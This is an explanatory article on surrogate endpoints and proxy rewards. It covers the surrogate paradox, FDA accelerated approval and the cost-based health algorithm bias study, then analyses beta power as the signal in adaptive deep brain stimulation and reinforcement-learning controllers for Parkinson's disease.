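The drug raises the share of patients with a quiet rhythm from 50% to 90%. In both groups, patients with a quiet rhythm are much less likely to die than the others, yet total deaths rise from 60 to 78. If the rhythm itself caused the difference in risk and the drug only quietened it, there would be 28 deaths. But the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, which causes 50 more deaths. Any added risk above 3.2 points would have outweighed the benefit. If the extra beats were merely a sign of scarring, quietening them would prevent no deaths, so even a slight added risk from the drug would leave patients worse off.

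The third arrangement can occur without a side effect. Suppose a drug improves the marker by one unit in 80 patients whose health doesn't depend on it, and worsens it by two units in 20 patients who lose a point of health for each unit it worsens. The average marker improves by 0.4 units and average health falls by 0.4 points. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that the paradox remains possible even when the marker is proven to affect the outcome, and in the right direction on average. Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment harms some people even though it worsens nobody's marker and a better marker harms nobody.

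What would rule the paradox out? *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that are jointly sufficient, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

1. Within each group, patients with better marker readings tend to have better outcomes.
2. Treatment shifts the whole spread of marker readings in the good direction, and doesn't merely raise the average.
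3. Among patients with the same marker reading, those on the treatment do at least as well as those off it.

If the untreated patients had the treated patients' marker readings but kept the untreated death rate at each reading, the first two conditions imply that deaths would not rise. In the table, they fall from 60 to 28. If the treated death rates then replaced the untreated ones, the third condition implies that deaths would still not rise. That condition does not hold in the table, where deaths rise from 28 to 78 because 7% of treated patients with a quiet rhythm die, compared with 2% of untreated ones.

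The third condition is harder to check than the second, which requires only marker readings. To check the third, a researcher has to follow treated patients until some of them die, and the surrogate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### How researchers validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to work, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect, so that once a researcher knows a patient's marker reading, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction:

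P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives Prentice's criteria in the form researchers commonly use. The treatment must significantly improve both the clinical endpoint and the surrogate, and the two must correlate. The treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint must also stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate.

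The drug in the table fails at once because it increases deaths. But the last test is seriously flawed, because a result can lose significance simply for lack of data. If a drug's benefit is barely significant, adjusting for almost any related marker may make it non-significant, so a small trial can make a mediocre surrogate look perfect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, also names lack of statistical power as a main obstacle to checking the criterion in a single trial. Yet taken literally, the criterion excludes nearly every surrogate, because few drugs act through one measurable channel. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist,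 describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Buyse and colleagues took another approach, pooling data from many trials and separating two kinds of association. The patient-level association is whether patients with better marker readings do better. The trial-level association is whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. To estimate it, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome in each trial, and fit a line through the results:

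effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on marker + error

If the points lie close to the line, a new treatment's effect on the marker gives a useful prediction of its effect on patients.

A marker can be associated with death among patients even when drugs' effects on the marker are unrelated to their effects on death. Three hypothetical drugs all raise the share of patients with a quiet rhythm from 50% to 90%, but their other effects add 0, 3.2 and 5 percentage points to the risk of death. Out of 1,000 patients given each drug, 28, 60 and 78 die, compared with 60 out of 1,000 untreated patients, so the first drug saves lives, the second makes no difference and the third kills. In every trial, patients with a quiet rhythm have a risk of death eight percentage points lower than the others, so the patient-level association is equally strong each time, but the drugs' identical effect on rhythm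 can't be used to identify which one saves lives.

FDA likewise treats trial-level evidence as typically the strongest support for a surrogate. But this evidence is hard to gather, because each trial adds only one point to the line and has to continue until the clinical outcome is known. For a rare disease, there may never be enough trials.

### Accelerated approval

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has validated it. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic. It lets a manufacturer sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real.

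The accelerated approval pathway gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a very successful leukaemia treatment. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of the accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 had become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. They also describe a failed approval, that of Avastin for metastatic breast cancer. FDA granted it in 2008 because the drug lengthened the time before tumours grew or the patient died. Four later trials did not confirm that effect or show longer survival, partly because the treatment caused deaths, and FDA finished withdrawing approval for this use in 2011.

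For years, confirmatory trials were the weak point. In 2022 a federal inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Once patients can get a drug from their own doctor, few want to join a study in which they may receive a placebo. Late that year, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must now report on their trials' progress about every 180 days.

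FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another draft guidance, says the agency generally expects the trial to have a realistic completion date and to have begun enrolment, and the company's progress and plans to make timely completion likely. FDA may make exceptions, such as for very rare diseases. Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer uses withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

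These rules still leave a lot to judgement. Sarepta's drug Exondys 51, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raises levels of the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. The trials showed less than 1%, but FDA approved the drug in 2016. Elevidys, the same company's gene therapy, missed the main clinical target of its confirmatory trial. FDA still granted it full approval for patients who could still walk, after families argued that improvements on secondary measures mattered to them.

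Many approvals based on surrogates also fall outside this system. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a 2026 study in which most US approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Regular approval, unlike accelerated approval, does not automatically require the drug's maker to confirm the benefit.

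### Predicting cost instead of need

Medicine has a tradition of checking drug surrogates. But hospitals and insurers in the United States adopted software that relied on a different kind of stand-in, and for years few people outside the companies examined it. The software chose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to people with complicated health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

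*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, about 4.8 against 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be considered automatically, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of that group instead of 17.7%.

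The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent around $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Using even an accurate forecast of spending to estimate need therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

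Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients with scores in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's manufacturer on records from 3.7 million insured patients, and found that a label combining health with cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

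This failure differs from those in CAST and ACCORD because cost had left out unmet need from the start. It was a poor measure of need even though nobody had pushed costs up or down. The researchers showed who would have received help under each label, but they didn't follow patients to see whose health improved. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have few diagnoses on record, so the count probably still understates the needs of people with the worst access to care.

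In 2021 Obermeyer and colleagues followed the study with the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what an algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then test the gap between the two for each group of patients. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from decision tools. The duty to look for such tools concerns those with inputs that measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, so it fits the cost algorithm poorly, because the fault there was in the label.

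### The same marker, moved another way

Validating a marker once isn't enough, because it may track the outcome under one treatment but not another. If an antibiotic lowers the temperature of someone with a bacterial infection, the fall is good evidence that the drug is working, but the same fall after paracetamol is no evidence about the infection. FDA likewise finds evidence from another drug more persuasive if that drug belongs to the same or a closely related class.

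For an automated controller, the intervention is the policy it follows. Evidence that beta power falls as patients improve on medication would therefore not show that they also improve when a policy lowers beta power by changing the current every two seconds. Likewise, marks may predict exam results when they rise because students have studied worked solutions, but may not when they rise because the software has learned when to offer a hint.

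Most of the designers' records are patient-level, such as sessions in which a patient had lower beta power and gave a better rating. The equivalent of trial-level validation would be to test several different policies on people and plot the change in proxy reward against the change in human return for each policy. Testing a policy takes so much clinic time that researchers would need a long time to collect even ten points for that plot.

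Another advantage of drugs is that a tablet approved this year will contain the same molecule next year, so the results of a confirmatory trial that finishes late still apply to the product on sale. A controller that keeps learning after its trial becomes a different intervention, and it may move the marker in a new way.

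## How well does beta power track the condition of a person with Parkinson's disease?

Beta power tracks slowness and rigidity fairly well but tracks tremor poorly. It drops when medication starts to work, but it also drops when the patient falls asleep or reaches for a cup, and heartbeats or walking can make it appear to rise. Clinicians have still built working treatments around it, mostly by limiting what they use it for.

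### Where the signal comes from

The electrode that stimulates the brain also records from it. Surgeons usually place it in one of two parts of the basal ganglia, the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus. The electrode has several metal contacts along its length. While one contact delivers current, the contacts on either side pick up a voltage from the many neurons nearby. The implant separates this voltage into frequencies and calculates the strength of each. Most patients have a peak in or near the beta range, and the clinician chooses a narrow band around that peak for the implant to track.

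Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, wears off between doses, so many patients alternate between "on" periods, when the drug controls their symptoms, and "off" periods, when slowness and rigidity return. The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta power is unusually high off medication and falls as symptoms improve, whether the relief comes from levodopa or from stimulation. Beta activity also comes in bursts, and longer bursts are associated with worse movement. Researchers concluded that an implant could use beta power to detect when a patient needs more current.

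Beta power was also chosen partly because it is convenient to record. Much faster brain rhythms, at 200 to 500 cycles per second, also change with medication, but current implants sample the voltage too slowly to record them.

### How threshold control works

Before switching on adaptive stimulation, the clinician sets a lower and an upper limit for the current. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians did this in ADAPT-PD, the largest trial so far. To set the lower limit, they looked for the lowest current that still controlled symptoms while the patient was on medication. The upper limit was the highest safe current they could find that controlled symptoms with few side effects while the patient was off medication. Some earlier studies let the current fall to zero, and in at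 least one of them symptoms sometimes came back.

The implant then varies the current between these limits. In single-threshold mode it works like this:

1. The implant updates its estimate of beta power every tenth of a second.
2. If beta power stays above the threshold for longer than a set time, between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the implant raises the current to the upper limit over a quarter of a second.
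3. If beta power stays below the threshold for that long, the implant lowers the current towards the lower limit equally fast.
4. After each change, the implant ignores the signal for about half a second, so that the change in current does not register as brain activity.

The aim is to cut long bursts short. Dual-threshold mode is much slower and follows the rise and fall of medication levels over the day. When beta power is above the upper threshold, the implant increases the current over two and a half minutes by default. When beta power is below the lower threshold, the implant reduces the current over about five minutes. Between the two thresholds, it does not change the current.

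To find the upper threshold for dual-threshold mode, the clinician sets the current to its lower limit and averages beta power over 30 seconds. The lower threshold is the same average at the upper current limit. The two thresholds therefore mark the range of beta power that acceptable doses of current produce in that patient. When beta power is low, the implant reduces the current, which tends to let beta power rise again, so the implant does not push beta power as low as possible.

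### What 17 to 20% of the variance means

Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity explains about 17 to 20% of the variance in motor severity across patients (a correlation of about 0.41 to 0.45). If beta power and severity both follow bell curves, the patient with more beta power will be the more severely affected one in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Estimating severity from beta power makes the typical error only about 10% smaller than guessing the average for every patient.

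These figures, which look weak for a signal that controls a brain implant, compare different people, while an implant follows changes within one person from moment to moment, as Koeglsperger and colleagues point out. The strength of the recorded signal also depends partly on where the electrode is placed. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whose beta peak measured 8.4 microvolts on the left side of his brain and 2.8 on the right, where the electrode sat slightly in front of the nucleus.

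Suppose one patient's beta power rises from 4 when he moves easily to 8 when he is slow, and another's rises from 1 to 2. Beta power tracks each man's condition perfectly, but the first man's lowest reading is twice the second man's highest, so no single threshold would work for both. Thresholds that a clinician sets for each patient avoid this problem.

The correlation across patients doesn't establish how well beta power tracks changes in one patient's condition. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to find that out, and the results are mixed. In *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease* (2023), He, Baig and colleagues asked 13 patients to reach for targets on a screen and found that lower beta power predicted faster movement.

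Alva, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical neurophysiological interrogation of motor slowing*, analysed recordings from 15 patients who moved a joystick on cue. For each frequency in the beta range, they compared movements that followed strong bursts with movements that followed weak ones. Bursts often slowed a patient most at a different frequency from the one where the patient's beta power peaked. Across frequencies within each patient, the correlation between power and slowing ranged from −0.69 to 0.86, with a median of 0.07.

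This matters because clinicians usually choose the peak frequency. Alva and colleagues calculated when an implant would have started stimulating if it had followed a slightly different frequency. About 75% of the starting times agreed when the frequency was one cycle per second away from the chosen one, and about 40% agreed when it was three cycles away. They used recordings and did not test this on patients, so nobody knows how much the mismatch would matter to a patient. The mismatch suggests that "beta power" covers several signals, some more closely tied to slowness than others.

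### Where the reading and the patient part company

Beta power does not track tremor, which many patients find one of the most visible symptoms. In He and colleagues' experiment, adaptive stimulation reduced tremor, but less than continuous stimulation did. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (2025), Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues followed four patients who tried both kinds of stimulation. One went back to continuous stimulation because it suppressed tremor better. That patient's tremor had reappeared as the current approached its minimum. However, Koeglsperger and colleagues note that patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials. If the lower current limit is high enough to control tremor, the implant may not need to detect it.

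Some patients have no usable signal. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD found a usable signal in 91.5% of the patients they examined off medication and 84.8% of those they examined on it. Some clinics had looked for a signal before enrolling patients, so these rates are probably a little high. The trial also accepted rhythms as slow as 8 cycles per second, and 31% of the peaks clinicians identified off medication were below the beta range. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a study that found beta activity on both sides of the brain in only 47% of 91 patients recorded during surgery, although the operation itself can suppress the rhythm for weeks.

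A low reading may also be unrelated to symptom relief. Beta power normally falls just before and during a voluntary movement, including in people with Parkinson's disease, so an adaptive implant may cut the current just as the patient tries to move. An experiment by He and colleagues tested whether this does any harm. Reaching improved as much with adaptive as with continuous stimulation. This is reassuring for short reaching movements, but the patients were tested in a laboratory only days after surgery.

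Beta power is also lower at night, and adaptive stimulation reduces the current in response. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), Busch, Kaplan and colleagues list long "off" periods in the morning and episodes of painful posture (dystonia) at night among the problems they had to correct after first setting up adaptive stimulation. They recommend checking that the upper threshold is low enough for the current to rise again after sleep.

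Beta power also drifts over days. Falciglia and colleagues found that each time clinicians set new thresholds, the patient's usual range of beta power gradually moved away from them. The implant could then spend long periods at its minimum or maximum current. The researchers trained a program to forecast each patient's range up to six days ahead, so that clinicians could update the thresholds in time. Clinicians still have to examine the patient to find out whether they feel better or worse, because a forecast of beta power doesn't measure that.

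The most worrying errors come from movement. An implant can pick up electrical interference from the heartbeat or the body's motion and measure it as beta power. One of Busch and colleagues' patients had high readings while walking, and the implant increased the current every time. When the team recorded the signal in the clinic, they found that interference caused most of the rise.

Dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much medication or stimulation can cause, is even more dangerous. It creates interference that the implant registers as high beta power. The implant then raises the current, which can worsen the dyskinesia and create more interference. For the patient with the walking problem, Busch and colleagues used the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper current limit, and delayed the implant's response by 3.6 seconds. All three changes made the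 treatment depend less on the raw reading.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, November 2025) reports the main results of the ADAPT-PD trial. The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on continuous stimulation and medication. They spent about a month on their usual settings, and then clinicians had up to two months to set up and adjust the adaptive modes. Patients who tolerated both modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which, and those who tolerated only one used that one. Dual-threshold mode was tried by 40 patients and single-threshold mode by 35.

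Patients recorded their condition in a diary in half-hour blocks. The main outcome was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, called good time here. The trial would meet its goal if at least half of the patients in each adaptive mode lost no more than a set amount of good time compared with continuous stimulation. It was therefore designed to test whether adaptive stimulation was nearly as good for at least half of them, not whether it was better.

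The researchers later changed how much good time a patient could lose. The original limit was one standard deviation, calculated from the trial's own results, so more variable results made it easier to succeed. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), which accompanied US approval of the feature that February, explains that this made a false positive more likely. The new limit of two hours a day was stricter, but because the researchers chose it after the trial had begun to produce results, FDA treated the findings as descriptive and did not accept a formal statistical test.

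The table adds figures from Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview by the company that makes the implant and ran the trial.

| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Lost no more than two hours of good time a day | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good time | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Average change in electrical energy delivered | −13% | −15% |

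Two hours is a generous margin, since Medtronic considers a change of more than one hour clinically meaningful. The percentages also leave out patients who did badly early on. FDA reports that clinicians set up dual-threshold mode in 46 patients and single-threshold mode in 43, but then excluded six from the first group and eight from the second because the mode worked worse than continuous stimulation or caused too many side effects. If those patients count as failures, the success rates fall to about 79% and 64%, still well above the 50% goal.

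The extra good time is harder to interpret. Patients knew whether their stimulation was adaptive or continuous, and hope can affect what they record in a diary. Clinicians had also just spent weeks adjusting the adaptive settings, while the continuous settings stayed the same. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that, in clinical experience, reprogramming a continuous stimulator tends to bring gains of about the same size. They also report that results varied widely between patients. In dual-threshold mode, good time rose for 22 patients and fell for 13. In single-threshold mode, it rose for 13 and fell for 16. Medtronic accepts that the trial cannot show that adaptive stimulation is superior.

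Even so, 44 of the 45 patients who completed the evaluation chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, including some whose diaries showed worse results on it. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues recorded no serious problems with the device through long-term follow-up, and all but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved during setup and adjustment. This is good evidence that clinicians can safely use beta power to guide stimulation in people who have a beta signal and tolerate the treatment.

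The energy result is a small example of a misleading proxy. One reason to deliver less energy is to make the battery last longer, so that the patient needs fewer operations to replace it. But recording and analysing brain activity also uses power. In single-threshold mode, the energy delivered to the brain fell by 15%, but Medtronic's figures show that median battery life also fell, by 4%.

### Eight patients at home, and a different rhythm

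Busch and colleagues set up dual-threshold stimulation in eight patients at a Berlin hospital and had them answer short questionnaires at home during two weeks of continuous and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Seven completed the programming. Their average rating of overall well-being rose from 5.9 points with continuous stimulation to 6.7 with adaptive stimulation, which was statistically significant. Ratings of general movement rose from 5.5 to 6.2, which narrowly missed significance, and tremor and dyskinesia hardly changed. Six of the eight chose to keep adaptive stimulation.

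These patients also knew which treatment they were receiving, and they had attended almost eight programming visits on average. The study is more informative about the adjustments needed to make beta power usable. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres, and the team had to move the thresholds. By the end, the lower and upper current limits were on average only 0.58 milliamps apart, around a typical continuous setting of about 2 milliamps. Even if beta power were completely misleading, most of these patients would still receive a dose close to one a clinician had already found acceptable.

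Stimulation suppresses beta power, so a low reading may mean that the medication is working or only that the current is high. Other groups have looked for a better signal. Gamma activity, at about 60 to 90 cycles per second, tends to become stronger when levodopa is working. During stimulation, it can also lock on to half the stimulation frequency, so a stimulator running at 130 pulses per second can produce a gamma rhythm at 65 cycles per second. This locked rhythm can still be measured when stimulation has suppressed beta.

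In 2024 Oehrn and colleagues published a blinded, randomised trial in which each patient used both adaptive and conventional stimulation at home. Gamma tracked the patients' medication state more accurately than beta power from the subthalamic nucleus, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues. Adaptive stimulation based on gamma reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptom without worsening other symptoms. The blinding makes this a fairer comparison than ADAPT-PD, but the trial was tiny, with four patients according to Omnicuris, a medical news site. The researchers also chose signals for each patient, so the result doesn't show that gamma would suit everyone.

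### A trigger or a target

These trials tested a complete treatment, in which an implant adjusts the current in response to beta power, within limits set by a clinician. They did not test whether a patient with lower beta power is better off. One ADAPT-PD mode responds to beta power within fractions of a second and the other over minutes, but Koeglsperger and colleagues judge their clinical results to be similar and suggest that some shared factor may matter more than the exact control rule. Researchers could find out how much the signal itself contributes by comparing an implant that follows the patient's beta power with one that varies the current equally often and by the same amount, but at random.

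Less beta power has not reliably meant better movement in studies comparing different kinds of stimulation. In He and colleagues' experiment, continuous stimulation suppressed beta power more than adaptive stimulation did, but patients reached for the targets equally well with both. Cui and colleagues' patient used each kind of stimulation for four weeks without knowing which he was receiving. His daytime beta power was higher on adaptive stimulation, yet his average score on a daily test of hand movement was slightly better, at 81 compared with 76. One man's scores are weak evidence, and a standard clinical examination found no clear difference. But in both studies, choosing a treatment by beta power alone would have favored continuous stimulation, even though patients did not move better on it.

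Aiming for the lowest possible beta power is also unwise. Beta activity has a normal role in movement, and a patient at the peak of a levodopa dose may have low beta power and troublesome dyskinesia at the same time. More current could then make the dyskinesia worse. A dual-threshold implant reduces the current in that situation.

The reward Gao and colleagues used to train controllers by reinforcement learning has no such lower threshold. Its penalty for high beta power is five times its penalty for full current. At any one step, full current therefore scores better than no current if it makes a high reading at least 21 percentage points less likely, even if the patient's movement doesn't improve.

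## What happened when controllers trained on beta power were tested on patients?

In four patients, researchers at Duke University tested controllers trained on this kind of reward. In their first trial, the controllers used much less energy than continuous stimulation, and the patients appeared to do about as well. In a later study, the team measured the proxy reward and the human return of six policies for each patient. In all four patients, the policy with the second-highest reward had the lowest human return, although the policy with the highest reward always came within 5% of the best human return.

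### How the controllers learned

Learning by trial and error usually takes far more trials than a patient who visits a clinic once a month can provide. The Duke team therefore trained its policies between visits, on recordings of earlier sessions. The first recordings came from a controller that set the current at random within safe limits and from a conventional feedback controller that clinicians and engineers had tuned. After each visit, the team added the new recordings and retrained the policies.

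Training uses two neural networks. The first takes the beta power of the past 20 seconds as input and sets the current for the next two seconds. The second predicts the total reward that would follow from a given current. Training adjusts the first network so that it sets currents for which the second predicts more reward.

Written as a formula, the later study's reward for each two-second step is:

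- *R* = −1 − 0.2*a* if beta power is above the patient's threshold
- *R* = −0.2*a* if beta power is below it

Here *a* is the current as a share of the maximum that clinicians allowed. They also set a minimum, which was 40% of the maximum for one patient and 60% for the other three. Changing the current could therefore raise a policy's reward by at most 0.12 points in a step, whereas bringing beta power below the threshold raised it by a full point.

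The reward did not include the patient's rating, hand speed or tremor, because the team considered one measurement per session too sparse to train on. The team used these measures to evaluate the finished policies.

### The first trial

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the first trial. The trial used almost the same reward, with a slightly larger penalty for current. On each test day, a patient tried two to four learned controllers, separated by sessions of continuous stimulation. Over the trial, each patient spent roughly 3 to 4.5 hours on learned controllers, 1.5 to 2.5 hours on continuous stimulation, and less than an hour with the stimulator off.

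The learned controllers used 20 to 55% less energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant saving in all four patients. Most comparisons of average beta power, hand speed, tremor and the patient's rating showed no significant difference between learned and continuous stimulation. Most comparisons with the stimulator off did show a significant difference, so these measures could at least detect the loss of the whole treatment.

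The team concluded that the learned controllers were non-inferior to continuous stimulation, which goes further than the evidence. The team looked only for significant differences and, unlike the ADAPT-PD researchers, did not test whether any loss stayed within a set limit. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and no patient can have had more than a few dozen with either treatment, so the team could have missed a moderate loss.

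Even so, the trial is reasonable evidence that a controller trained on beta power can save energy for short periods in a clinic without obvious harm. But it pooled the results of different learned policies, so it doesn't show whether the policies that earned more reward served patients better.

### Six policies for each patient

The later study allows that comparison, although Gao and colleagues designed it mainly to test a method for estimating human returns from old records. They tested six policies, each over more than ten sessions. Five were learned, and the sixth always delivered the lowest permitted current as a benchmark for the worst performance. Clinicians had to see at least moderate benefit from a policy before it was tested for that long.

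These are the results for the first patient, whom the researchers call patient 0, in order of environmental return. Environmental returns are sums of penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Environmental return | Human return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64.18 | 182.12 |
| 5 | −80.69 | 104.80 |
| 1 | −128.96 | 187.36 |
| 4 | −129.82 | 158.04 |
| 2 | −131.37 | 174.78 |
| 3 | −134.84 | 182.23 |

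Policies 0 and 5 earned far more reward than the others. Policy 0 also did well by the patient, with a human return only slightly below the best, but policy 5 was the worst of the six for the patient, 44% below policy 1. Policy 3 earned the least reward, yet its human return was slightly higher than policy 0's. An engineer who saw only the rewards would have discarded policy 3 and kept policy 5 as a second choice.

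The other three patients' results are odd in the same way. The contrast is sharpest in patient 2, whose two highest-scoring policies had similar environmental returns (−79.18 and −80.63) but very different human returns (163.55 and 69.42).

If the two rankings were unrelated, the worst policy for the patient would land in the same place on the reward ranking in all four patients only about once in 216 times. So there is probably a common cause, and the policy with the lowest permitted current is an obvious candidate. In the first trial, the team noted that two of the patients had pronounced tremor that came back within seconds at low current. Constant low current also has the smallest possible energy penalty. However, Gao and colleagues do not identify which row of each table is this policy. If it is the one that did worst, it was never trained on beta power, and the reward did not reflect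 how bad it was.

A rough calculation from the published returns casts some doubt on that explanation. Over a session of 300 steps, using the lowest current instead of the highest adds 36 points to the reward for patient 0 and 24 points for the others. But the policy with the second-highest reward beat the third by 48 points in patient 0 and by 43 to 62 points in the others. Lower current could account for the whole gap only if sessions lasted at least 13 minutes for patient 0 and at least 18 to 26 minutes for the others, depending on the patient. Gao and colleagues say only that sessions lasted more than ten minutes. Unless they were much longer, the policy that served each patient worst also had fewer high beta readings than the four policies below it. That would be surprising if the policy always used the minimum current, because less current normally means more beta activity.

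The tables don't report the two penalties separately, or the three parts of the human return (rating, hand speed and tremor), so it is impossible to tell whether the patients disliked these sessions because of tremor, slowness or something else.

### Why the correlations are negative

For each patient, Gao and colleagues report two correlations between the environmental and human returns of the six policies. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two returns follow a straight line, and the rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order of the policies under each return. The last column of the table is a new calculation from the published returns.

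| Patient | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation without the policy that had the lowest human return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.396 | −0.2 | +0.24 |
| 1 | −0.477 | −0.6 | −0.53 |
| 2 | −0.599 | +0.086 | +0.34 |
| 3 | −0.275 | +0.086 | +0.77 |

All four Pearson correlations are negative. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the reward function, which gives only penalties, while human returns are always positive. This explanation is mistaken because a correlation depends on how far each value is from its average, which does not change when the same amount is added to every value. If every policy for patient 0 received a bonus of 200 points, all six environmental returns would be positive and the correlation would still be −0.396.

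Another experiment by the same researchers provides a counterexample. They had eight policies ask questions about an image in a simulated dialogue, and used a computed score in place of the human return. All eight environmental returns were negative and six of the eight scores were positive, yet the correlation between the scores and the environmental returns was +0.606.

Recalculating the four patients' correlations from the tables gives the same figures as the paper, including the minus signs. So among these policies, higher reward tended to go with a lower human return.

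The evidence for that tendency is weak, though. With only six policies, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant, and none of these is. Removing a single policy also makes the correlation positive in patients 0, 2 and 3, and quite strong in patient 3, while patient 1's stays negative. The rank correlations, which are less sensitive to one extreme value, are close to zero in two patients. The data therefore don't support a general rule that more reward makes patients worse off, but they do suggest that the reward was a poor guide to the order of the policies and didn't indicate which one was worst.

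The penalty for current complicates these comparisons, but Gao and colleagues also compared beta power itself with the patients' results across all clinical sessions. It correlated only weakly with the speed of either hand. Its correlations with tremor and the patient's rating were low to moderate in three patients and strong in one. The weak link with hand speed is surprising, because the team reported in its notes from the first trial that slowness in one hand correlated with beta activity on the opposite side of the brain in every patient.

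### Would choosing by reward have hurt anyone?

The next table, also calculated from the published returns, shows how much each patient would have lost if a clinic had measured only the environmental returns and chosen the policy with the highest one. The loss is a share of the best available human return. The other columns give the loss from choosing the policy with the second-highest environmental return and the average loss from picking one of the six policies at random.

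| Patient | Highest reward | Second-highest reward | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 22% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 58% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 57% | 16% |

Choosing a policy by reward would have beaten a random choice in every patient, and in patient 3 it would have found the best policy. Any claim that the negative correlations prove the proxy was harmful must also account for the results in this column.

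Part of the answer is that there was little to lose by choosing badly, because clinicians had already rejected policies that did not help enough, and safe limits on the current kept the remaining ones fairly similar. Apart from the worst policy, patient 2's human returns all lay between 158.53 and 165.62, so almost any method of choosing would look good if it avoided that policy. Selecting by reward avoided it only narrowly. The worst policy had the second-highest reward, 1.45 points below the highest, and that gap is smaller than the penalty for two high beta readings in a session. A different set of test sessions could easily have reversed their order and given the patient the worst policy.

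The results also do not show that training made anyone worse off. Establishing reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it requires comparing a trained policy with the base policy, here the controllers that produced the first recordings. The tables contain no human returns for those controllers. They also omit the order in which the team trained the five learned policies, so readers cannot check whether the human return fell as the reward rose.

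Gao and colleagues say that most policies trained during early exploration achieved no more than 60% of the final policies' average return. They don't specify which return they mean, but a percentage makes more sense for the positive human returns than for penalties. If they mean the human returns, this suggests that patients did better with the later policies, although clinical screening may explain some of the improvement.

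### Training in simulated brains

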